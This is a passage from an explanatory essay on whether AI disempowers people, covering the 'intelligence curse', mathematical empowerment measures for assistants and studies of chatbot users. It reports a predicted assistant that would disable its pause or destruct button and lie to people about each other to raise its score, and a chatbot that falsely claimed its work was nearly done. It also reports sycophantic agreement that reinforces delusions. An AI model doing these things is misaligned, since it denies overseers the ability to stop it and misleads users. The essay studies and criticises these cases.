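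Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first and then to cut jobs further up the hierarchy, so people starting their careers would lose leverage long before senior managers. People who own land, energy or AI systems might gain throughout. Drago and Laine predict that landlords and energy companies will earn more than ever, even as cafés and marketing firms fail. Tenants without wages will struggle to pay rent, but they reply that much of the economy could go on without ordinary consumers because companies and states can trade with each other. Their argument about power does not depend on how far AI is already displacing workers, because workers are in a weaker position to demand higher pay as soon as employers could replace them.

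Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people. Such governments have little financial reason to educate anyone beyond the workers they need to get the oil out. Drago and Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists have studied for decades.

Their own examples show that the outcome can vary widely. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014 each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how rulers judge the threats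 to their power. If that is right, people can keep some leverage without being economically useful, but they may have to frighten the government to use it.

### Whether institutions can adapt

Norway is the more hopeful case. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and ordinary Norwegians have benefited. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy and capable civil service Norway had before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. If AI wealth works like oil wealth, countries with good institutions may manage well.

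But Norway isn't a full test, because oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue. The state still needs people to work and pay taxes, and it relies on human police and officials, whom oil can't replace.

Retired people are perhaps better evidence for adaptation. They do little paid work, yet many democracies protect their pensions, partly because they vote. Drago and Laine count votes, along with taxes and profits, among the reasons powerful organisations care about ordinary people. A defender of their argument can reply that pensioners earned their pensions by working, and that their children still work. Still, governments sometimes serve people whose labour they don't need, so political rights may not fail as soon as jobs disappear.

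Whether rights last may depend on when people act. A chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* warns that institutional reforms alone won't be stable, because people's leverage may be falling while the reforms are still under way. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) goes further, claiming that AI systems undermine institutions' ability to adapt by short-circuiting their decisions and isolating people from each other, and that deploying AI within an institution immediately gives it a "half-life". This seems too strong, since a hospital that books appointments with AI can still change its rules, and its staff can still talk to one another. The warning about timing is more convincing, because workers who can still strike have a better chance of winning a share of AI profits, or a legal right to one, than workers whose employers no longer need them.

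### Whether slow diffusion helps

People may have plenty of time to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI changes society only as people turn it into products and then adopt them, and that each stage can happen only so fast. A review on the legal site Jotwell gives an example. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic and social transformation to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI.

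This is a good objection to forecasts of mass unemployment within a few years, including some of Drago and Laine's, but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, which has always been described as a slow process. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a smooth path over several decades could still end with AI able to substitute for people in much of their work. People would have more time to respond to a slow loss, but responding would seem urgent less often.

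Much therefore depends on what jobs in AI control would involve. If a company can't run without the people who supervise its AI, they can threaten to walk out, and the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would survive in a new form. If supervisors only approve whatever the software has prepared, the company could drop them as soon as the law allowed.

Early economic data may not settle the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues include a model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, and collapse only later. Rising wages would therefore fit both views, which makes the theory hard to test. But labour's share of American GDP has been stable for over a century, and a lasting fall would be evidence for the theory. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI. Drago and Laine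 suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022. If that share rose towards what oil states get from oil, governments would depend less on their citizens' earnings.

### Whether humanity loses or owners win

Another objection is that even if most people lose influence, humanity as a whole would not. Shareholders who replace a chief executive with software still own the company and can change the software, sell the business or collect the profits. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a tail risk of this kind, in which AI as capable as people radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. That would be an extreme version of the structural complaint about ownership, and it doesn't require machines to control anybody.

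Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may lose power too. AI systems may work too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee, and an owner who insists on understanding every decision will lose business to one who doesn't. This is possible, but owners have never needed to understand everything their companies do. Most shareholders in a large oil company couldn't explain how it drills a well, and they still get their dividends. They would lose control only if they could no longer tell whether the company was serving them, or if nobody would enforce their orders when it wasn't. As long as people control the courts and police, concentrated ownership seems a more likely danger than owners losing control.

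The tenant who has lost her job may not care whether she lost her influence to a shareholder or to software, but the remedies differ. If owners hold the power, governments can tax them or spread ownership more widely, and shares in the AI companies would give her back some of that influence. If people can no longer control the companies, the shares would bring her income but no influence.

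## Can empowerment be defined precisely enough to guide a machine?

Anyone who wants AI to preserve people's influence needs a way to tell when people are losing it. Moon and Boudreaux count the people who can settle a group's decisions. Other computer scientists measure how much one person's actions can change what happens next, and some want to build AI systems that keep this measure high. Such a system could help people without knowing their goals, so it would avoid the kind of mistake made by the lease agent's developers, who assumed that every tenant wants a low rent. But this would work only if the measure rises and falls with something people care about.

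### Formal empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, open with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. This suggests that people value being prepared. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes a maxim of the scientist Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

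Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv turned this idea into a formula in 2005. They borrowed the concept of channel capacity, which is the most information that a noisy line, such as a telephone wire, can reliably carry. In their version, a person puts information into the world by acting, and the later state of the world carries it. Formal empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

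*E(s) = maxₚ I(A; Sₙ | s)*

Here *s* is the person's present situation, *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, and *Sₙ* is the situation after the last of them. The letter *p* stands for a set of probabilities, one for each sequence she could choose, and "max" means that we use whichever probabilities give the largest result. *I* is mutual information, which is how much the actions reveal about the outcome:

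*I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s)*

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. *N* equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ *N*, so eight have an entropy of 3 bits. The formula takes an observer's uncertainty about the outcome and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and she could make them so by picking one sequence for each outcome and choosing among those at random. With *N* reachable outcomes, this gives

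*E(s) = log₂ N*

Suppose the tenant's neighbour who uses a wheelchair lives in a building with eight floors. When the lift works, she can go to any floor and has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. When it breaks down, she can only stay where she is and has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. She also has 0 bits if the lift takes her to a random floor whatever she presses, because formal empowerment measures control and not just the number of places a person might end up. A less serious fault removes only some of her empowerment. In a lift with two buttons that goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, she would have about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

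The probabilities *p* are used only to score her situation, not to predict her behaviour, so she keeps her 3 bits even if she never leaves home. Like capability, formal empowerment describes what a person could do. She must also be able to perceive the results of her actions. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the measure as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism.

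Salge and colleagues see an advantage in the formula not being tied to a particular task. It applies equally to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium. But someone still has to choose how many steps to look ahead and which features of the world to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the term "sensor" for whatever selects those features. If the sensor records only the neighbour's floor, her empowerment is 3 bits. Also recording whether a light she can switch is on raises it to 4 bits without any change in her life.

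### Helping without guessing the goal

Researchers first used formal empowerment to give robots and simulated animals a motive of their own. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead trained assistants to increase a human's formal empowerment, a method they call assistance via empowerment (AvE). The usual alternative is goal inference, in which an assistant watches what a person does, estimates her goal and helps her reach it.

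In the simplest example, a person faces four doors and wants to get through door C. If an assistant wrongly infers she wants door B, it opens only B. An assistant that increases her control opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because she can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues then compared the methods in a simulation where heavy blocks hemmed in a person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. In the harder scenario, the person started in the centre with a block on each side, and each method had 100 trials with randomly placed goals.

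| Assistant's method | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference with two candidate goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference with two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference with every space as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raising formal empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's real goal. She waited beside it, and because she had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more about what she wanted. An assistant that tried to raise her formal empowerment would have moved the block, because it took away a place she could go. That approach is slower, though, and Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference works better when the possible goals are few and known.

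Du and colleagues also tested the approach on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could replace commands that it rated much worse than the alternatives, but it couldn't see the flags. Each player flew 50 rounds with each of two copilots, without being told how they differed. The researchers rewarded both copilots for successful landings, but also rewarded one for keeping the craft controllable. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% with the other.

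This is a large improvement, but the study didn't quite test formal empowerment, which took too long to calculate during a game. The copilot instead simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. The other copilot had to pick up the player's aim from their commands but wasn't purpose-built for inferring goals, so the study didn't compare the method with a system that was.

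The players reported that the better copilot made the craft more stable but left them less control over the side thrusters. The machine did more of the flying and the players got where they wanted more often, a small example of machine autonomy and human agency rising together. But when the researchers gave controllability too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing, like signing a lease, uses up options, so a machine that only preserves options may stop people from ever using them.

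### When one person's gain is another's loss

Most assistants work among people other than their user. Suppose an AI agent books meeting rooms for a manager. With its help, she can arrange her week in 16 ways instead of 4, but the rooms it reserves leave her colleague with 2 possible arrangements instead of 8. If every booking works as planned, each person's formal empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrangements available to them.

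| | Manager | Colleague | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 ways, 2 bits | 8 ways, 3 bits | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| After | 16 ways, 4 bits | 2 ways, 1 bit | 5 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that maximised total bits would be indifferent to the bookings, because the manager gains the 2 bits that her colleague loses. An agent that maximised total options would make the bookings, because the total rises from 12 to 18. An agent that protected whoever was worse off would not make them, because the lower figure falls from 2 bits to 1. All three rules use the same measurements, so we can't choose between them by measuring empowerment.

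An agent told only to help the manager would ignore the colleague. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied such assistants and called the harm they can do "bystander disempowerment". They add up a bystander's influence over her own future throughout an episode with a trained assistant, then compare it with the total when the assistant acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered her. Their measure is closely related to formal empowerment, but uses the mutual information under a given pattern of behaviour instead of the maximum.

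Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this must happen. Call an action a trade-off if it helps the user and costs the bystander at least *δ*. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the random one, by a total of *η*, and everything else it does differently gives the bystander at most *ε*. Then she loses overall whenever

*η × δ > ε*

For example, if she loses 0.3 bits in each of ten extra trade-offs, 2 bits of help elsewhere can't make up for the 3 bits lost. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it makes clear that chances to harm bystanders do damage only if the assistant takes them.

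The experiments used 400 randomly generated layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal, and never rewarded them for helping the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
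|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both ends of the range, 27% and 96%, come from the most capable assistant. When it tried to infer the user's goal, it froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it did this because her movements were noise that made the user's goal harder to serve. The assistant trained on empowerment calculated the user's future as if the bystander moved at random, so it had allowed for her movements and had less to gain by stopping them.

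Weaker assistants hindered the bystander in other ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

The trapped bystander shows a problem with the baseline, which is an assistant that moves boxes at random. That assistant will sometimes free her by accident, so one that leaves her alone counts as disempowering her, even though she is no worse off than with no assistant. The percentages also count a layout as disempowering however small the loss, and we can't estimate from a tiny grid how often this happens in offices. The contrast between 27% and 96% is more informative, because the two assistants had the same abilities and differed only in what they were trained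 to do.

Yang and colleagues found 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander. They then trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. They gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether that was right.

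### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals. Their assistant does not try to work out which goal a person has. It considers a wide range of goals she might have, estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one if she tried, and combines the answers:

*W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ*

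*W* is her power in bits, *V(g)* is her chance of achieving goal *g*, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent *ζ*, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, gives more weight to reliable results. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit, of power, the same as her formal empowerment. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different prizes in total, has a 50% chance of getting whichever prize she wants, so her power is log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

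The estimates of *V(g)* allow for bounded rationality, which means that people decide with limited attention, knowledge and skill. The assistant models a person as acting partly from habit and otherwise tending to choose better options, though not always the best. It assumes that she expects other people to follow social norms, and that she prepares for the worst the assistant might do within its commitments. The assistant can therefore raise her measured power by making commitments.

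Menus illustrate the difference from formal empowerment. If a person is eight times as likely to pick the option she wants as to pick any other single option, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the figures in the last column.

| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Formal empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 1.0 bit | 0.66 bits |
| 7 | 57% | 2.8 bits | 1.19 bits |
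| 50 | 14% | 5.6 bits | −0.02 bits |

Formal empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows because it doesn't account for her mistakes. On the newer measure, she does best with seven options and worse with fifty than with two, which fits the common experience of giving up on a long list. But even with seven options she picks the wrong one 43% of the time, which is tolerable when she is choosing lunch but alarming when she is choosing medicine. Raising *ζ* to 3 would shorten the ideal menu to three or four options. But the formula uses one value of *ζ* for everything, so a designer who set it for medical choices would also shorten the lunch menu.

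### Sharing power between people and over time

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the measure from axioms, which are conditions that they think any fair measure should meet. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as the first doesn't end up weaker than the second. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing. These and several others lead to a formula for the power of a whole group:

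*P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)*

The sum runs over people, and *ξ* sets how much weight the formula gives to the weakest. In the meeting-room example with *ξ* = 1, the sum is initially ¼ + ⅛, so *P* is about 1.42 bits. After the bookings, the sum is 1/16 + ½, and *P* falls to about 0.83 bits. An assistant following this formula would therefore try to leave the colleague some rooms.

Heitzig and Potham wanted to protect a person's last real choice. With *ξ* = 1, reducing one person's options from two to one can't be justified by any increase in the options of one other person who also had two. It can be justified if two others each go from two options to eight. In general, the protection holds against gains to at most 2^*ξ* − 1 such people. Protecting one tenant's last choice against gains to a million others would require a *ξ* of about 20, and the assistant would then attend almost entirely to whoever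 was worst off. Heitzig and Potham accept that this degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

A last formula extends the measure over time:

*L = −log₂ mean[(Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]*

*Pₜ* is the group's power at a future time *t*, and *γ*, which is less than 1, gives later times less weight. The mean is over the ways the future might unfold. The parameter *η* penalises power that is uneven over time, and *ρ* penalises uncertainty. For example, if *η*, *ρ* and *ξ* are all 1 and *γ* is ignored, *L* is 1 bit for one person who has 2 bits of power in each of two months. If the person has 4 bits in the first month and none in the second, *L* is slightly below zero, although the total is the same. The assistant would therefore avoid giving the person wide choice in one month if that left them with none in the other.

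Heitzig and Potham make an assistant favour actions with a high *L* without always choosing the one with the highest *L*. They do this because their measure almost certainly misses something important about power, and an assistant that maximised *L* might sacrifice whatever the measure misses.

### How such an assistant would behave

So far the evidence is mostly mathematical. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. The experiment couldn't test how the robot would share power between people because there was only one person on the grid.

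Heitzig and Potham also predict from simple models that the robot would label its buttons so that people know what it will do, drive on the side of the road that people expect, and usually divide resources equally. It would ask for confirmation before carrying out some commands, because people misspeak and cannot change their minds after an irreversible act. If a fairly patient person errs 10% of the time, the robot asks twice under the 2025 formula but only once under the 2026 formula, because the newer formula also counts the delay before a successful command takes effect.

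More troublingly, Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. If it estimated that its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. They say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase measured human power. This seems a weak defence, because people most need to switch off a machine when its measurements are wrong. Developers could separately require a working off-switch, but safety would then depend on that requirement, and one attraction of the programme was that safe behaviour would follow from the objective alone.

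The formula also doesn't prevent people from becoming dependent on the assistant. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as if it might at any moment start acting at random, or even reducing people's power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to cope without it. The same adjustment might also be useful for a lease agent that its supplier could withdraw.

### Options that are not worth having

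Counting options treats them all as equally valuable. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that this can seriously mislead an assistant. Suppose the neighbour in the wheelchair can have one of two control panels. The first has four buttons, which open her door, call the lift, ring her carer and turn on the heating. The second sets the corridor lights to any of 1,000 shades. The first gives her 2 bits of formal empowerment and the second about 10, so an assistant that maximised formal empowerment would install the second.

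Another fault is harder to detect. Suppose an electrician miswires the first panel, so that the carer's button opens the door and every other button also does something she didn't intend. Someone who knew the wiring could still tell from the result what she had wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term "goal revelation" for how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from what happens. The mistake changes neither goal revelation nor formal empowerment, but she never gets what she wants until she works out the wiring.

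They prove that a person's ability to achieve her goals sets a minimum for goal revelation, and formal empowerment sets a maximum. If she can reliably achieve many different goals, she must have some formal empowerment, but plenty of formal empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can achieve anything. The gap also appears outside contrived cases. In simulations of random environments that ruled out both of these faults, the measures agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

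Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the wiring problem because it is based on whether people achieve their goals. It avoids the lighting problem only if the list of possible goals leaves out most of the 1,000 shades. Each goal on the list counts equally, so listing every shade separately gives lighting far more weight than heating. The designer's choice of goals therefore sets the weights that Sen thought comparisons of capabilities require, though no one has argued for them.

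Heitzig and Potham hope that language models' general knowledge of what people want could help supply the list. They also suggest giving more weight to goals the user seems likely to have. This would be a sensible compromise with goal inference, but it would bring back some of the mistakes Du and colleagues wanted to avoid, and a person with unusual aims would get less help with them.

### Wrong models and false beliefs

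The assistant's estimate of a person's power depends on how accurately it models that person. If it wrongly concludes that the woman choosing from menus is only three times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other, the formula leads it to offer her two options instead of seven, and she never gets the chance to show that she could handle more. Disabled people have long faced this treatment from guardians. Heitzig and Potham also worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that overstate people's power, and they call for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

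Manipulation is another weak point because it can leave every option in place. An assistant might spend months persuading the tenant that she would rather not move. She could still rent any flat she could have rented before, so her formal empowerment would be unchanged. Heitzig and Potham's measure would also stay the same, because it covers every goal she might have, regardless of which one she has. Their assistant therefore gains nothing by changing her goals, which is an advantage over a system rewarded for keeping her satisfied. But if the company behind it also wanted commission from her landlord, the measure would not penalize the persuasion. It also would not measure whether her new preference was authentically hers.

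An assistant could even raise the score by lying to people about each other. Suppose two neighbours would each help mend a shared fence only if they expected the other to turn up. The assistant could falsely tell each that the other had agreed. Both would then come and be able to achieve more than if they had known the truth. Heitzig and Potham list this as a possible behaviour and suggest a penalty when people's beliefs about each other differ from the assistant's own predictions. A fixed penalty would not prevent the lie if the gain in measured power exceeded it.

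### Whose power counts

Someone also has to choose how much weight each person gets, and measurement can't settle that choice. The value of *ξ* determines how much the manager may gain at her colleague's expense. A designer must first decide whether to include the colleague in the calculation at all, and a company selling assistants to managers has little reason to do so. Heitzig and Potham expect that very large systems would also raise disputes over population ethics and who counts as human.

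Using the formula also means taking a side in the dispute over domination. To estimate a person's chance of achieving a goal, Heitzig and Potham average over the goals other people might have. If a landlord could evict the tenant at will, but only one in a hundred of his possible goals involved doing so, her chance of keeping her home would hardly fall. Carter and Kramer, who tie freedom to the probability of interference, would accept that result, but Pettit would say that the formula leaves out most of what is wrong with her position.

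Formal measures can probably guide machines in narrow settings, such as a game with one player, where designers know which outcomes matter and can check the results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective for an AI system. They suggest using logs to monitor systems that people already use, by comparing how often users achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If an update to a benefits agent made claimants' success rate fall towards chance, the developers would have good reason to think claimants had lost control, even if claimants still rated the agent highly.

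This is a safer use of the idea, since people can check a misleading monitor against other evidence before acting on it. The monitor would still need a record of what claimants were trying to do, which most logs don't contain. Logs of the manager's agent would also cover how well her week went but not the effect on the colleague who couldn't find a room.

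## Do people who rely on AI gain control over their lives or only feel that they do?

People can feel in control when they are not, like the Lund volunteers who defended a choice they had never made. Claimants could rate a benefits agent highly while losing control, because a rating records how they feel about using it. Interviews record how much control people feel they have. Evidence about actual control comes mainly from chat transcripts, trials of skill and tests of AI systems, and mostly from different people than those interviewed.

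### What daily users report

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025. The researchers came from Google and the research firm Gemic. The main participants used a chatbot every day, usually ChatGPT. These participants recorded video diaries, gave two-hour interviews at home or at work, and often went through their recent chats with the researchers.

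Participants most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these perceived gains into five dimensions. The names in the table are pseudonyms.

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Get tasks done | Liam photographed a broken door to find out what a part was called, and fixed it |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar has philosophical conversations that help him structure his thoughts |
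| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela calms down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy analyses a person's LinkedIn profile to prepare for an interview |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and shape them | Koh learnt enough about autism to judge the clinicians helping a son |

Participants reported fewer structural gains than other kinds, and their examples are about getting through a system, not changing it. They generally didn't feel that AI helped them influence the labour market, the government or technology. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. These responses are roughly what we would expect during gradual disempowerment, but few people felt able to influence the labour market before chatbots either.

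The personal gains felt large enough to outweigh serious failures. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she believed it had helped her leave a religious cult and had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Continued use is therefore evidence that people think they are better off overall, but they could be wrong.

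People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela was juggling several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and her "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used AI for lesson plans and emails and thought of it as a tool. Isaac, who said his upbringing had already taught him that he had a say in his life, reported no gain.

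Angela may really have gained the most, since advice is worth more to someone who has nobody else to ask. Or she may have started from such a low point that any help felt enormous. Her life might also have improved without the chatbot, because people rely on chatbots most when things are at their worst, and bad periods often end. A blood test could confirm that her prediabetes was gone, but not that the chatbot was the reason.

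Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish causes and that some of the gains may be illusory. They also deliberately chose keen users, so we can't infer from the study how common such gains are. Participants couldn't report losses they hadn't noticed, such as a worse price that a bargaining agent had accepted for them.

### When people adapt to having little

Philosophers have a more general reason to distrust reports like these. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described how people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference and distinguished it from a deliberate decision to want less. For example, a tenant who stops wanting a garden because she can't afford a flat with one becomes more satisfied without gaining anything.

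Sen often cited a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the country. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, gave another example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). A woman named Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot.

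Expectations similarly distort people's reports of what they have gained. A tenant who never expected her landlord to answer will feel powerful when a letter drafted by a chatbot gets a reply, while a tenant whose landlord has always answered will hardly notice. A survey of how empowered they felt would partly measure how badly each had been treated before.

But Elster's fox doesn't describe the people in the Google and Gemic study very well. Angela hadn't learnt to put up with her manager, and most participants still worried about AI's effects on society. If they had adapted in Elster's sense, they would have decided that influence over society wasn't worth having.

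A common objection is that discounting what poor people say about their own lives is paternalistic. Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) makes a version of this objection, criticising the habit of treating women in other cultures as "dupes of patriarchy". It argues that many women in Delhi who veil know exactly what they lose and gain by it, and are bargaining within limits they didn't choose. Angela could say much the same, because she knew what ChatGPT had replaced. She told the researchers that a friend used to do what it now does for her.

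Narayan's objection is strong against anyone who wants to overrule people's choices, but weaker against anyone who only doubts that their satisfaction measures their control. We can doubt that Angela's chatbot got her manager fired and still not want to take the chatbot away from her. The same doubt should apply to everyone, including Teddy, a confident salesman, who knows no better than Angela what would have happened without AI.

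People's own accounts are still the best evidence of which choices matter to them. People are probably more reliable when asked specific questions, such as whether the landlord did the repair or whether they could have refused the contract, than when asked how empowered they feel. Complaints deserve particular attention, since adapting to hardship is more likely to make people overlook a problem than imagine one.

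### Looking for disempowerment in transcripts

*Who's in Charge?* studied conversations instead of interviews. Two of its four researchers, including the lead author Mrinank Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The four researchers defined a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

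Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might leave her with the right facts but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, against her own values. Or she might keep her own view but run out of time and submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express it.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors have this potential too, because patients depend on them for medicines and for an understanding of their illness, but a good doctor doesn't disempower patients. Claude models rated the potential for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, on a scale from none to severe. In a severe case, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion about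 a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions across many parts of their life.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The assistant agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, or called a partner "toxic" when asked for a verdict, more often than it made things up, which it seldom did.

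A few conversations contained signs of actual harm. About one in 2,100 had evidence that the user had adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 had evidence that the user had acted against their values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but above average where they had come to believe something false. This makes sense, because people who knew they had been misled would no longer hold the false belief.

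This is a problem for developers who train AI on people's ratings. They often use a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people will like best. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answer the preference model rated highest, from as many as 32, didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. This suggests that training on preferences doesn't strongly encourage assistants to disempower people or protect people from it.

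The low rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the severe cases are distributed among users. If conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs were spread evenly, someone who has 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one. If they were concentrated among a few vulnerable people, most users would never have one, and those few might have dozens. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell which is closer to the truth.

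Errors also matter more when a problem is rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. The check against human ratings doesn't rule this out, because ratings within one level of each other on a four-level scale counted as agreement. The researchers may also have undercounted actual harm, because they could detect it only if the user mentioned it in the same chat, and many people who regret a message won't go back to tell the chatbot. The figures also describe only Claude. They are a reasonable guide to where problems occur, such as in relationship advice, but not to how many people AI has harmed.

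### Acting effectively on someone else's values

Sharma and colleagues hold that agency without authenticity is not empowerment. A man who wins back his girlfriend with a skilfully written message has acted effectively, but if the message expressed feelings he doesn't have, he hasn't gained control over his life. Koralus had the same worry about people becoming more productive as their judgements stop being their own.

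The claim seems right, but authenticity is not enough for empowerment either. By this definition, a prisoner can be situationally empowered if she understands her position and acts on her own values within it, and so can a tenant who knows she has to sign whatever her landlord offers. The researchers accept this and treat whether the world fits a person's values as a separate question. But under this definition, even a rate of zero wouldn't show that AI had given anyone more choices.

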